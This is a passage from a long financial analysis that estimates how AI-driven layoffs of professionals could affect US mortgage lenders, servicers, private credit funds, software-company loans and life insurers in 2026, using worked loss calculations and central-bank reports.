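| Laid off when unemployment is below 6% | 1.4 | $252,000 | 11% | 26% |
| Laid off when unemployment is above 8% | 2.8 | $504,000 | 22% | 30% |
| Drives for Uber on $45,000 | 9.3 | $1,680,000 | 75% | 93% |

Even the smaller loss is more than twice the $110,000 that a typical household in the top tenth has in the bank, so the family will have to spend less for many years. That will keep demand in the economy weak long after unemployment has fallen.

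But the average loss is not enough to cause a mortgage default, because a family whose mortgage takes 30% of its income can usually pay. On these figures, a high earner who finds another professional job within a year would probably keep the home, and the danger to lenders comes from borrowers who search for much longer or never return to well-paid work. The loss of the Uber driver whom Citrini treats as typical is more than three times the average for men laid off in a severe recession.

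AI could make such cases more common than they were between 1974 and 2008. Most of the men in the study could look for the same kind of work at another firm, but a product manager may find that every firm needs fewer product managers. The national unemployment rate would then be a poor guide to her prospects, because it could stay below 6% while hiring in her profession almost stopped.

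## US mortgages in 2026: a stress calculation for professional job losses

American households owed a record $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, 70% of it in mortgages. But relative to the size of the economy, they owe about a third less than in 2008. Furman puts household debt at 66% of national output, down from a peak of about 98%, and debt payments at 11% of income, down from 16%. A wave of professional layoffs would therefore hit households in better financial shape than those of 2007. In a rough calculation, mortgage lenders' losses depend more on house prices than on the number of layoffs.

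### Who owes what, and who would take the losses

The balances in this table are New York Fed figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026).

| Debt | Balance, end of September 2026 | Who bears most of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.37 trillion | Federal agencies on about two thirds, banks and private investors on the rest |
| Car loans | $1.73 trillion | Banks, credit unions, finance companies and bond investors |
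| Student loans | $1.66 trillion | The federal government |
| Credit cards | $1.29 trillion | Banks |
| Home-equity lines | $0.48 trillion | Banks and credit unions |

A home-equity line lets an owner borrow against the home on top of the first mortgage. Balances on these lines grew by $23 billion in the third quarter, the biggest rise since 2005, but they are still small compared with mortgage balances.

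Mortgage borrowers have much stronger credit records than they did during the housing bubble. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, notes that lenders now make almost no mortgages to people with credit scores below 620, and that most new loans go to people with scores above 760. In the third quarter, the 25th percentile score for new loans fell slightly, by six points. But a high credit score offers little protection against a later loss of income.

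Most American mortgages also have a rate fixed for 30 years, and in 2025 about half of borrowers were still paying less than 4%. A $400,000 loan costs $1,686 a month at 3%, but $2,526 at 6.49%, the average rate on new loans at the end of June 2026. Owners with low-rate loans can keep up their payments for longer on savings or a partner's salary. In Britain, most borrowers fix their rate for only two or five years, so a laid-off worker may need a new deal when lenders are least willing to offer one.

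Home equity is the other large difference from 2008. About one borrower in four was in negative equity after the last crash. In 2025 the share was about one in fifty, according to the property-data firm Cotality. Most laid-off owners could therefore sell their homes and repay their loans, as long as prices held up.

### Where borrowers are already falling behind

Missed mortgage payments have risen over the past year, mostly on loans with direct government backing, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's survey, as reported by McBride. These loans include FHA loans, which mainly serve buyers with less money, and loans that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees for veterans and serving soldiers. Other mortgages, including those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, are called conventional.

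| Type of mortgage | Delinquent, third quarter of 2026 | Change over a year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.73% | +0.11 |
| VA | 5.00% | +0.50 |
| FHA | 11.74% | +0.96 |
| All | 4.42% | +0.43 |

The gap between FHA and conventional loans is wider for serious delinquency. The share of loans at least 90 days late or in foreclosure rose by 1.97 percentage points for FHA loans and 0.13 points for conventional ones. In the third quarter, delinquency rose most in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana, Arkansas and Kentucky, none of which is a centre of technology or finance.

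Credit cards show a similar split. The New York Fed economist Donghoon Lee says in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) that card delinquency rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, above all in lower-income neighbourhoods. During the pandemic, card companies issued a larger share of new cards to people with low incomes and low credit scores, and those accounts are now doing worse.

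Most of the borrowers in trouble in late 2026 are not the product managers and engineers of the 2028 scenario. That is only mildly reassuring. Few professionals have lost their jobs so far, so their low delinquency rate doesn't show how they would cope if many did.

### What Fannie Mae guarantees

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, pools them and sells securities backed by the payments. If a borrower misses a payment, Fannie Mae pays investors the missing amount. For this guarantee, it charged an average of 0.485% a year in 2025 (Fannie Mae, 2025), or about $1,940 a year on a $400,000 loan. Fannie Mae owned or guaranteed 24% of the country's single-family mortgage debt in March 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Freddie Mac does the same job on a slightly smaller scale.

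When a software engineer in Seattle defaults, Fannie Mae takes the loss instead of the investors who hold these securities. Fannie Mae then passes part of the loss to mortgage insurers and to investors who have agreed to share the risk. This is a major difference from the private mortgage securities of 2007, whose holders had to guess how bad the loans were.

But Fannie Mae has little equity for its size. Its net worth was $116.5 billion in June 2026, and its guarantees covered about $4.1 trillion of mortgages the previous autumn, a ratio of about 35 to 1, which is as much leverage as Bear Stearns had. Fannie Mae can operate with this much leverage because the US Treasury has promised to put in up to a further $113.9 billion if its net worth falls below zero. The limit for Freddie Mac is $140.2 billion.

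Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are still in conservatorship, the legal arrangement under which a federal agency has run them since September 2008. The Trump administration's effort to return them to private owners had collapsed by November 2026, according to Pascus (2026), *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to address their ownership "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). If the government released them with weaker backing, investors would again have to care how much equity the two companies have.

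Professionals are more likely than other borrowers to have mortgages outside this system. In 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy loans of up to $832,750 in most of the country and $1,249,125 in the most expensive areas. Larger mortgages, known as jumbo loans, usually stay with the bank that made them, which bears any loss in full. Job losses among well-paid people would therefore cost banks more, relative to the agencies, than the national two-thirds share implies.

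### How much lenders would lose

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It multiplies five numbers:

loss = jobs lost × share of those workers with a mortgage × share of them who default × average balance × share of the balance lost

| Input | Moderate case: steady house prices | Severe case: prices fall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar jobs lost | 3 million | 8 million |
| Share with a mortgage | 60% | 60% |
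| Share of those who default | 7.5% | 20% |
| Average balance | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Loss on each default | $72,000 (18%) | $160,000 (40%) |
| Number of defaults | 135,000 | 960,000 |
| Total loss | $10 billion | $154 billion |

Three million jobs are about 9% of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counted in 2026, and 8 million are a quarter. Eight million is also close to the number of jobs of all kinds that employers cut in 2008–2010. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, about two in five families had a mortgage, and closer to two in three among high earners. The average borrower owes about $267,000, but professionals owe more, so the table uses the $400,000 loan from the earlier examples.

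The default rates come from research on homeowners after 2008. Among households that could not afford their payment, 7.5% of those with a reasonable amount of equity were in default, as were nearly 20% of those with little or none. The $72,000 is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's average loss when they dispose of a bad loan.

For the severe case, suppose a $500,000 home falls to $350,000, and foreclosure costs another 20% of the lower price in legal fees, repairs and a discounted sale. The lender recovers $280,000. It loses 30% of a $400,000 loan, or 41% of a $475,000 loan to someone who put 5% down. The table uses a 40% loss rate for all borrowers, which is harsh, since most owners have far more than 5% equity.

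Changing one thing at a time shows what drives the result.

| | House prices steady | House prices fall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million jobs lost | $10 billion | $58 billion |
| 8 million jobs lost | $26 billion | $154 billion |

Lenders would lose more from 3 million layoffs in a housing crash than from 8 million layoffs without one. Increasing layoffs from 3 million to 8 million multiplies the loss by 2.7, while the fall in house prices multiplies it by 5.9 because it raises both the number of defaults and the loss on each one.

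Layoffs can push house prices down, as they did in Houston. A 30% national fall would be about as large as the one after 2006. Nobody knows whether layoffs alone could cause a drop that large when the US has few empty homes.

Such a crash would also hurt borrowers who are not professionals. The 4.8 million laid-off borrowers in the severe case owe $1.9 trillion, which leaves about $11.5 trillion of other mortgages. If an extra 3% of that debt defaulted and lenders lost 40% of it, the loss would grow by $137 billion, to $291 billion.

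### Compared with bank capital and with 2008

| Amount | |
|---|---|
| Severe case, laid-off professionals only | $154 billion |
| Severe case, including other borrowers | $291 billion |
| Treasury money paid to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after 2008 | About $190 billion |
| Loans of all kinds that US banks wrote off, 2008–2010 | About $475 billion |
| Losses in the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test | More than $550 billion |
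| Equity of all US insured banks, 2025 | About $2.5 trillion |

If banks held 40% of the laid-off professionals' mortgages, because so many are jumbo loans, they would lose $61 billion, or 2.5% of their equity. Even if they bore the entire $291 billion loss, they would lose about 12% of their equity. The economy has more than doubled in dollar terms since 2009, so $291 billion is now about 1% of a year's national output. The $475 billion that banks wrote off in the last crisis was more than 3% of a year's output at the time.

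Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have more trouble absorbing their losses. If they took the other 60% of the losses on professionals' mortgages, they would lose $92 billion, roughly half of their combined net worth. Their share of the losses on other borrowers' mortgages could use up much of the rest, and the Treasury might have to support them again. This would be expensive for taxpayers but would not cause a run as long as investors believed the Treasury would pay.

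The Federal Reserve's stress test estimates how 22 large banks would fare in a deep recession. The 2025 version assumed unemployment of 10%, almost the same as in Citrini's scenario, and a 33% fall in house prices. The banks' projected losses on credit cards alone were $158 billion, yet their best-quality capital still came to 11.6% of risk-weighted assets, far above the 4.5% minimum. But estimates of how borrowers behave in a recession have to come from past recessions, when well-paid graduates mostly kept their jobs, so the test may underestimate losses at banks that lend mainly to them.

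The default rate is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from a period when most unemployed people could expect to find similar work again. If professional jobs disappeared for good, far more than a fifth of laid-off borrowers might eventually stop paying. At a 50% default rate, losses in the severe case would be $384 billion instead of $154 billion. That would be dangerous for some banks, but it would be less than a sixth of the banking system's equity even if the agencies paid nothing.

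Lenders would also lose money on home-equity lines and credit cards. In a foreclosure, a home-equity line is repaid only after the mortgage. If the owner of the $500,000 home owes $300,000 on the mortgage and $100,000 on a home-equity line, and foreclosure brings in $280,000, the mortgage lender loses $20,000 and the home-equity lender loses its full $100,000. If the laid-off borrowers owed 15% of all home-equity debt and a fifth of what they owed became worthless, lenders would lose $14 billion. If the 8 million laid-off workers owed $10,000 each on credit cards and 30% of that went unpaid, banks would lose another $24 billion.

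Those sums could be larger by the time people default, because people who lose their salaries can still borrow up to their existing credit limits. The New York Fed's *Household Debt Balances Decreased Slightly; Credit Card Delinquency Transition Rates Remained Steady* (2026) reports that card limits rose by $85 billion and home-equity limits by $19 billion in one quarter. Banks can cut unused limits, and often do in a recession, but that removes the cushion for people who were counting on the credit in place of savings.

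On these numbers, losses on laid-off professionals' household debts are unlikely to break the banking system by themselves. They could do more damage if banks were also losing money on company loans and office mortgages, since the same equity has to cover all the losses.

### Recent buyers and technology cities

Some borrowers have almost no equity even in a stable market. A family that buys a $500,000 home with 5% down owes $475,000. If it had to sell immediately at the same price, selling costs of 6% would leave it with $470,000, which is $5,000 less than it owes. If it then lost a salary, it would meet both conditions of the double trigger. At a mortgage rate of 6.49%, its monthly payment is about $3,000, which would use up savings quickly.

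Rising prices used to get such families out of danger within a year or two, but that is less certain now. Fannie Mae estimated that prices rose 3.7% in the first half of 2026 but expected a rise of only 2.3% for the whole year. Prices have already fallen a long way in some places, including Austin, a technology centre, where by 2025 they were roughly a fifth below their 2022 peak. That was enough to wipe out a 20% down payment made at the peak. No wave of foreclosures followed, and the most likely reason is that most of those owners still had jobs. Austin would be one of the first places to watch if technology companies began mass layoffs.

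A bank that lends mostly in one such city could lose far more than the national average. For example, a bank might have assets worth 12 times its equity, half of them local mortgages. If a quarter of its mortgage borrowers lost their jobs, a fifth of those defaulted and the bank lost 40% on each defaulted loan, it would lose 2% of the value of its mortgages, or 12% of its equity, which would mean a bad year. If half of the borrowers who lost their jobs defaulted, the bank would lose 30% of its equity, which might frighten depositors.

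Lists of risky housing markets are little help in finding these banks. HousingWire's *Florida, California counties top list of high-risk housing markets* (2026) reports a ranking by the data firm ATTOM in which risk was concentrated in Florida and California as unemployment and foreclosures rose. Such a ranking identifies places where people are already struggling, but the danger from AI would be greatest where professionals are still doing well.

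The risk in San Francisco is especially hard to judge because AI could raise or lower house prices there. *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes a local estate agent, Veronica Peter, who says new AI wealth is driving fast growth in the luxury markets of San Francisco, New York and Miami. If AI replaced many professionals, the companies selling it would probably do well, and their staff could buy the homes that laid-off accountants and lawyers had to sell. If the AI boom ended instead, share prices and luxury home prices would fall together, but fewer people would lose their jobs to AI. Lenders in San Francisco would suffer most if AI kept replacing workers after investors had decided that AI companies were overvalued. This is possible because a company's software can be useful even if its shares are overpriced.

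### Mortgage companies that must pay when borrowers don't

Nonbank companies made about two thirds of American mortgages in 2022 and held the right to collect payments on 54% of outstanding mortgage debt, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators. Rocket, one of the largest, bought its rival Mr. Cooper in October 2025, and the combined company collects payments on about one in six American mortgages.

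Servicers cover borrowers' missed payments and eventually recover the money, but they need cash in the meantime. Suppose a servicer handles $100 billion of mortgages and earns a typical fee of 0.25%, or $250 million a year. If borrowers stop paying on 5% of the loans, the servicer has to cover about $30 million a month. Under the four-month limit that Fannie Mae introduced in 2020, the total reaches $120 million, nearly half a year's fees. The servicer may also have to cover property taxes and insurance.

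Servicers could have to pay much more on FHA and VA loans. Most of these loans go into Ginnie Mae securities, which have no four-month limit. The servicer has to keep paying until the borrower catches up, the foreclosure ends or it buys the loan out of the pool. In the same example, twelve months of payments would cost $360 million. Because delinquency on these loans is already high, a general recession would be more dangerous for servicers than a slump confined to professionals.

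The banks that provide servicers' short-term credit lines can demand more collateral or refuse to renew the lines. Refinancing, which kept servicers supplied with cash in 2020, is now falling. *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year* (Once, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae's executives expect refinancing to keep falling and missed payments to rise.

If a big servicer failed, its borrowers would still owe their loans and the guarantees would still protect investors. But someone else would have to take over its millions of accounts, and it might be hard to find a buyer for a business that was losing money every month. Laid-off borrowers asking for forbearance could wait weeks for an answer. New mortgages would also become harder to get, because the same companies make most of them, and house prices would fall further because fewer people could buy.

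### First Republic: safe borrowers, frightened depositors

First Republic, a San Francisco bank, lent mainly to rich professionals and their businesses. Its typical home-loan borrower had a credit score of about 780, the same as in Citrini's scenario, and had borrowed about 60% of the home's value. At the end of 2022, nonperforming loans made up 0.05% of the bank's assets. The bank failed on 1 May 2023.

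First Republic's trouble came from interest rates. When they rose in 2022, the cheap, long-term mortgages it had used to attract customers lost value. If new loans earn 6.49%, an investor would pay only about $267,000 for a $400,000 loan at 3% with 30 years left. The real discount is smaller because many borrowers move house and repay early. The bank estimated that its property loans were worth $19.3 billion less than their value in its accounts, a shortfall larger than its $17.4 billion of equity.

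A bank can survive such a gap for years if its depositors stay, because the borrowers keep paying. But First Republic's depositors had little reason to stay, since about two thirds of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 limit. When Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, collapsed on 10 March 2023, First Republic's customers started withdrawing their money. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic to show confidence in it. Excluding that $30 billion, its deposits fell 58%, from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to about $75 billion at the end of March.

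First Republic paid the departing customers with money borrowed from the Federal Reserve and other lenders, at higher rates than many of its mortgages earned. The loans covered the immediate withdrawals, but the bank was going to lose money every month. When it published the deposit figures in late April, its shares collapsed, and within a week regulators had closed it and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. No depositor lost money, but the FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $13 billion.

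Layoffs would not normally cause this kind of loss. Interest rates usually fall in a slump, which would make old, low-rate mortgages more valuable. Layoffs could cause it if inflation kept rates high while professionals were losing their jobs, as in the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's model. Banks have not fully recovered from the last rise in rates. In the autumn of 2025, their securities were still worth over $300 billion less than the banks had paid for them.

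Mass layoffs would weaken a bank like First Republic in another way, because its borrowers are also its depositors. A laid-off couple with $110,000 in the bank might withdraw $10,000 a month to live on, long before they missed a mortgage payment. The bank would lose deposits while few of its loans were delinquent. Customers with more than the insured $250,000 in their accounts could leave before delinquencies rose.

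## Private credit, life insurers and AI debt in 2026

The bank equity that absorbs losses on mortgages also has to absorb losses on company loans. In Citrini's scenario, software companies stop repaying their debts before their former employees do, and most of their lenders are private credit funds. The worldwide private credit market is worth about $1.8 trillion (Noonan, 2026, *Private Credit and Stablecoins Pose Risks Beyond Size, BoE Governor Bailey Warns*). That is more than the $1.3 trillion of subprime mortgages outstanding in early 2007, but the economy has grown since then, so it equals less than 6% of a year's American output, compared with about 9% for subprime mortgages in 2007.

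A market of that size could still cause problems elsewhere in the financial system. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in November 2026 that private credit might not move the system on its own but "could be one domino in a chain reaction". He was speaking as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies. The danger depends mostly on who has lent to the funds and how quickly those lenders can ask for their money back.

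### Lending against subscriptions

When a private equity firm buys a software company, it often borrows part of the price from private credit funds, and the company has to repay the loan. Lenders liked business software because customers paid a subscription every year and found it expensive to switch, as Vukelj (2026) explains in *Private Credit*. Many of these companies made little or no profit, so lenders based some loans on annual recurring revenue, the subscription income a company can expect over a year. They usually agreed to switch to an earnings test later.

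Suppose a private equity firm pays $600 million for a company with $100 million of annual recurring revenue, and borrows $200 million of the price at 10%. The company spends $75 million a year to run the business, mostly on salaries, and $20 million on interest, which leaves $5 million. The loan contract includes a covenant (a condition the borrower must keep meeting) that the loan may not exceed 2.25 times recurring revenue.

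AI can reduce that revenue in two ways at once. If customers pay per user and cut a tenth of their staff, revenue falls to $90 million. If they also win a 10% discount by threatening to build their own version, it falls to $81 million. The loan is now almost 2.5 times revenue, which breaks the covenant, and the company has only $6 million to pay $20 million of interest. To find the other $14 million, it would have to cut costs by almost a fifth, which would mean more layoffs.

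The lender may still get all its money back, because the private equity firm put in $400 million and loses that first. The company would have to lose more than two thirds of its value before the lender lost anything. If a buyer paid three times revenue for the weakened company, or $243 million, the sale would cover the loan. At twice revenue, or $162 million, the lender would recover 81 cents on the dollar. The original price was six times revenue, but buyers would pay far less if they stopped believing that customers would renew.

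Lenders became choosier in early 2026, when Anthropic's launch of Claude Cowork made investors fear that companies would replace software subscriptions with their own programs. Vukelj reports that software's share of direct lending to companies owned by private equity firms fell to 15% by value, from 22% in 2025 and a peak of 27% in 2020 and 2022. Most software deals in 2026 refinanced or extended existing loans with the same lenders, which keeps lenders' exposure from growing but does little to reduce it.

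Lenders give some software companies better terms than others. Calero, which sells expense-management software, paid 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate on a $350 million loan. The merged sales-software companies Highspot and Seismic paid 4.75 points above it and were also allowed a covenant based on recurring revenue.

### Few software defaults so far

Estimates of private credit defaults vary widely because there is no agreed definition. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) gives the investment bank Houlihan Lokey's figures, and Yang's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%*, gives those of the rating agency Fitch.

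| Measure of defaults in 2026 | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Houlihan Lokey, share of loan principal | 0.8% (second quarter) | 1.5% (third quarter) |
| Houlihan Lokey, share of borrowers | 2.5% (second quarter) | 3.7% (third quarter) |
| Fitch, share of borrowers over 12 months | 6.1% (July) | 6.3% (August) |
| Fitch, software borrowers only | 1.2% (July) | 0.6% (August) |

Both firms count more than missed payments as defaults. Houlihan Lokey includes broken covenants, which caused about 98% of the rise in the third quarter. Chris Cessna, a managing director there, told Noto that lenders often respond to a broken covenant by waiving or changing the condition, without taking a loss. Fitch includes loans that struggling borrowers have had to extend and loans on which they have stopped paying interest in cash. Under payment in kind, the lender adds the unpaid interest to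 the debt, so a $200 million loan at 10% grows to $220 million in a year. Deferred interest and payment in kind made up 47% of the defaults Fitch recorded over the year.

Fitch's overall rate is a record, but software has the lowest rate of any sector it tracks. Healthcare, industrial and manufacturing borrowers are all at 9.9%. Houlihan Lokey also finds healthcare in the worst condition, and blames companies that borrowed to buy clinics and other providers faster than their earnings grew. AI therefore explains little of the distress in private credit up to the autumn of 2026.

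Investors expect this to change. The yield on software companies' syndicated loans, which lenders can trade, rose from around 9% earlier in 2026 to more than 13% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026). At 13%, the company in the example would owe $26 million a year in interest, more than it could pay even if it kept every customer.

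Most borrowers do not have to refinance yet. About $65 billion of software loans falls due in 2028 and 2029, and roughly $45 billion of that is rated B- or lower, deep in junk territory. Software customers also tend to leave only when their contracts end. A low default rate in 2026 could therefore mean either that AI is doing little harm to software companies or that the harm will take two or three years to reach their lenders.

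If software companies owed a quarter of the whole $1.8 trillion, their debt would be about $450 billion. That is probably too high, since private credit also includes property loans and other lending unrelated to buyouts. If 40% of the $450 billion defaulted and lenders lost half of that, they would lose $90 billion, a little over half of what lenders lost on professionals' mortgages in the severe case of the stress calculation.

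### How a fund can face forced sales when its investors can't leave

Investors in a traditional private credit fund commit their money for years. Newer funds, many of which sell to individuals, let investors request withdrawals every quarter but usually pay out no more than 5% of the fund each time. The Federal Reserve found in its November 2026 stability report that business development companies were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than coming in, according to a summary on the Chinese business site Yicai (Fan, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*).

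A 5% limit slows a run, but the withdrawals can still add up. A fund might hold $200 million of loans, financed with $100 million from investors and $100 million from banks. If it pays out 5% of investors' remaining money every quarter for a year, investors withdraw $18.5 million. To keep its leverage at 2 to 1, the fund must also repay $18.5 million to the banks, so it needs $37 million in all.

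In a normal year, borrowers might repay a fifth of the loans, or $40 million, and the fund wouldn't have to sell anything. But it could hardly make any new loans, so the withdrawals would first affect companies that hoped to borrow. If borrowers could repay only half as much because they couldn't refinance, the fund would have to sell loans or let its leverage rise. American law allows a business development company up to two dollars of debt for each dollar of equity, so its leverage could rise somewhat. Because withdrawals are limited, investors who expect a queue may ask for money before they need it, or ask for more than they need.

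The banks can demand cash faster than the investors can. A bank typically lends a fund a set percentage of the value of the loans it pledges as collateral. If the percentage is 55%, the fund can borrow up to $110 million against its $200 million of loans, and it has borrowed $100 million. If the bank then decides that $50 million of software loans no longer count, which can happen even if no software company has missed a payment, the limit falls to $82.5 million and the fund must repay $17.5 million.

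The software loans are the obvious ones to sell because the fund can no longer borrow against them. If buyers pay 70 cents on the dollar, the fund is forced to sell $25 million of these loans at a loss of $7.5 million, even though no investor has withdrawn money. Other funds that lent to the same companies may then have to value their loans at 70 cents too, and their banks may ask them for cash.

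At this leverage, however, the fund can survive the losses. The sale costs it 7.5% of its equity. Even if all $50 million of its software loans became worthless, its investors would still have $50 million and the banks could recover everything they lent. A firm with Bear Stearns's leverage would have failed after losing 3% of its assets.

Moody's, another rating agency, put American banks' loans to private credit firms at roughly $300 billion in mid-2025. The Federal Reserve's much broader figure, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*, is close to $1 trillion. It covers the largest US banks' exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles, utilities and companies set up to finance AI projects. Much of that exposure is to strong companies. A 5% loss on it would be about $50 billion, or about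 2% of the banking system's equity. Banks are more likely to cause trouble by withdrawing credit from private credit funds than to fail because of them.

### Life insurers have thinner cushions

Life insurers own private credit directly and through funds. A saver might buy an annuity that promises 5% a year. If the insurer earns 8% by lending the money to companies, it keeps the difference. This attracted private equity and credit firms, which could use the savings to buy the loans they were arranging. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2023 that insurers with close ties to private equity held about a tenth of the American life insurance industry's assets.

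An insurer has less equity relative to its assets than a credit fund. Suppose an insurer has $8 of equity for every $100 of assets (leverage of 12.5 to 1) and holds $20 of those assets in private credit, a quarter of it in software. A 20% loss on the $5 in software would cost the insurer $1, or 12.5% of its equity. A fund with leverage of 2 to 1 and a quarter of its loans in software would lose only 10% of its equity from the same 20% loss, although software makes up five times as large a share of its assets.

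Capital rules can add to the pressure on an insurer before any borrower defaults. American regulators require roughly $1.50 of capital for $100 of loans with an ordinary investment-grade rating, but about $9.50 if the rating falls to the middle of the B range. If all $20 of private credit suffered such a downgrade, the insurer would need another $1.60 of capital, a fifth of its equity. Insurers usually hold well above the minimum, so many could absorb this. One that couldn't would probably sell its ordinary corporate bonds, because private loans are hard to sell quickly. Those sales would raise borrowing costs for companies with no connection to software or private credit.

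The insurer could also pay a reinsurer to take over some of its promises. Many reinsurers are in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where the rules can let a company hold less capital against the same promises. Moody's estimated that American life insurers had moved roughly $800 billion of reserves offshore by the end of 2023. If the reinsurer fails, the American insurer still owes its policyholders in full. It often has some protection because the assets backing the promises stay in the United States, in a trust or in its own accounts. But when the reinsurer belongs to the same group as the insurer, the group may still carry the risk, as Citrini suggests.

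Savers can't easily run on an insurer. An American who cashes in an annuity early usually pays a penalty, which falls to zero over several years, and state guarantee funds cover most people for at least $250,000. Still, life insurers have had runs. In the summer of 2007, professional investors withdrew $18 billion from short-term securities that American life insurers had issued. *Self-Fulfilling Runs* (2020), by Nathan Foley-Fisher, Borghan Narajabad and Stéphane Verani, attributes at least 40% of that to investors' fear that others would withdraw.

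In February 2023, Italian regulators froze withdrawals at Eurovita, a life insurer owned by the private equity firm Cinven, and customers had to wait most of the year for access to their money. Higher interest rates had reduced the value of Eurovita's bonds, as they had at First Republic, and customers were cashing in their policies. Other Italian insurers and banks organised a rescue, and the trouble did not spread.

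### Furman's case against contagion

Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, argues that an AI bust would cost investors a lot of money but probably would not cause another 2008. One reason is that business development companies have low leverage. Another is that they fund their loans with debt that matures closer to when the loans do, instead of borrowing overnight. High leverage and overnight borrowing were most of what turned moderate losses into a panic in 2008.

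Furman argues that the dangerous assets are the ones everyone believes are safe, such as AAA mortgage securities in 2006. Investors in the riskiest AI companies are plainly worried, so they have less reason to panic when something goes wrong. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, sold bonds paying 9.6%, and buyers later demanded a yield of about 15%. Insurance against a CoreWeave default costs about 12% of the insured sum a year. If bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar, that price implies a 20% chance of default each year, or somewhat less after allowing for the insurer's profit.

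This argument is convincing for AI companies' bonds but less so for layoffs, because investors can worry about CoreWeave and still be complacent about other risks. By Furman's own test, the assets to examine are those people still treat as safe, such as fixed annuities and prime mortgages to well-paid professionals. Most of the confidence in the mortgages seems justified, because they have government backing or large amounts of equity behind them. Annuities are harder for outsiders to judge.

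Nervous lenders also protect themselves by lending less. A fund can reduce its own risk by refusing to refinance a software company, but the company may then have to cut staff. Furman's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a financial panic than a credit squeeze, which is a less dramatic form of the fourth link in the chain.

Furman also says the risks are growing. In 2024 the five biggest AI spenders put about half of the cash their businesses generated into capital investment, mainly data centres and chips. Over the four quarters before November 2026, the share was 95%. Borrowing paid for about 9% of their investment in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

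### Warnings from three central banks

The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) all published stability reports in November 2026, and they were more worried than Furman about hidden risks. According to Lichtenberg, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". It was similarly hard to know where subprime losses lay in 2007.

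The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress more likely to spread. The financing is circular when, for example, a chip designer invests in a company that uses the money to buy the designer's chips. If the customer fails, the chip designer loses both a buyer and an investment. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) is more reassuring about banks' direct holdings, but warns that a fall in AI assets could still hurt banks with little direct exposure through their close links with other financial firms.

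Leverage is low at credit funds but high at some other financial firms. Fan reports that the Federal Reserve found hedge-fund leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013, concentrated in a small number of funds. It also found that life insurers' leverage was still high by past standards. Layoffs would not hurt these hedge funds directly, because many of their biggest positions are in government bonds and shares. But if falling markets forced the funds to sell government bonds, long-term interest rates could rise just when borrowers needed lower rates.

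The Bank of England reported a small example of this. Sales by indebted hedge funds helped push up the French government's borrowing costs in 2026. Little of the trouble spread to other countries, and British markets kept working well. The episode gives some support to both views, because leverage made the fall in bond prices worse but the system coped.

None of these warnings is mainly about jobs. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature in the ECB's review, comes closest. According to EconoTimes's summary, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), lenders could be exposed through companies whose businesses AI is changing. An indicator built for the research shows that a sizeable share of companies face AI-related opportunities and risks, mostly in information technology and finance.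 That supports the idea that one technology could hurt many borrowers together. But the indicator counts companies likely to gain from AI along with those likely to lose, so it gives little idea of how many loans would go bad.

Interest rates are a more immediate concern. An energy shock from the conflict in the Middle East had raised inflation, and the ECB notes that major central banks were tightening policy. Most private credit loans have floating rates, so a rise of one percentage point would cost the software company in the example another $2 million a year. The Bank of England says high public debt has left governments less able to respond to a shock.

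### When AI investment falls first

AI could also cause layoffs if it disappoints its investors. Companies might then cancel data centres and chip orders, and the people who build and supply them would lose their jobs. In that case, trouble in financial markets would come before the layoffs, as it did in 2007–2008.

| AI-related debts and commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2023 | $130 billion |
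| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | More than $680 billion |
| Publicly traded debt outstanding | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Leases that seven large companies have signed but not started | More than $1 trillion |
| The same companies' guarantees and purchase commitments | More than $2 trillion |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Their commitments differ from debts. The leases run for years, and a dollar due in ten years is less of a burden than a dollar due today. For example, $1 trillion of lease payments due in equal parts over 15 years would be worth about $650 billion today at an interest rate of 6%. The companies may also never have to pay anything on many of the guarantees.

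EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes chip makers' guarantees of the future value of their chips, which help weaker companies borrow to buy them. These guarantees are most likely to cost the chip makers money in a bust. Suppose a maker promises that $100 million of chips will still be worth $40 million in three years. If demand is strong, it pays nothing. If the chips are worth only $15 million, it owes $25 million, probably to many customers at once and when its own sales are falling.

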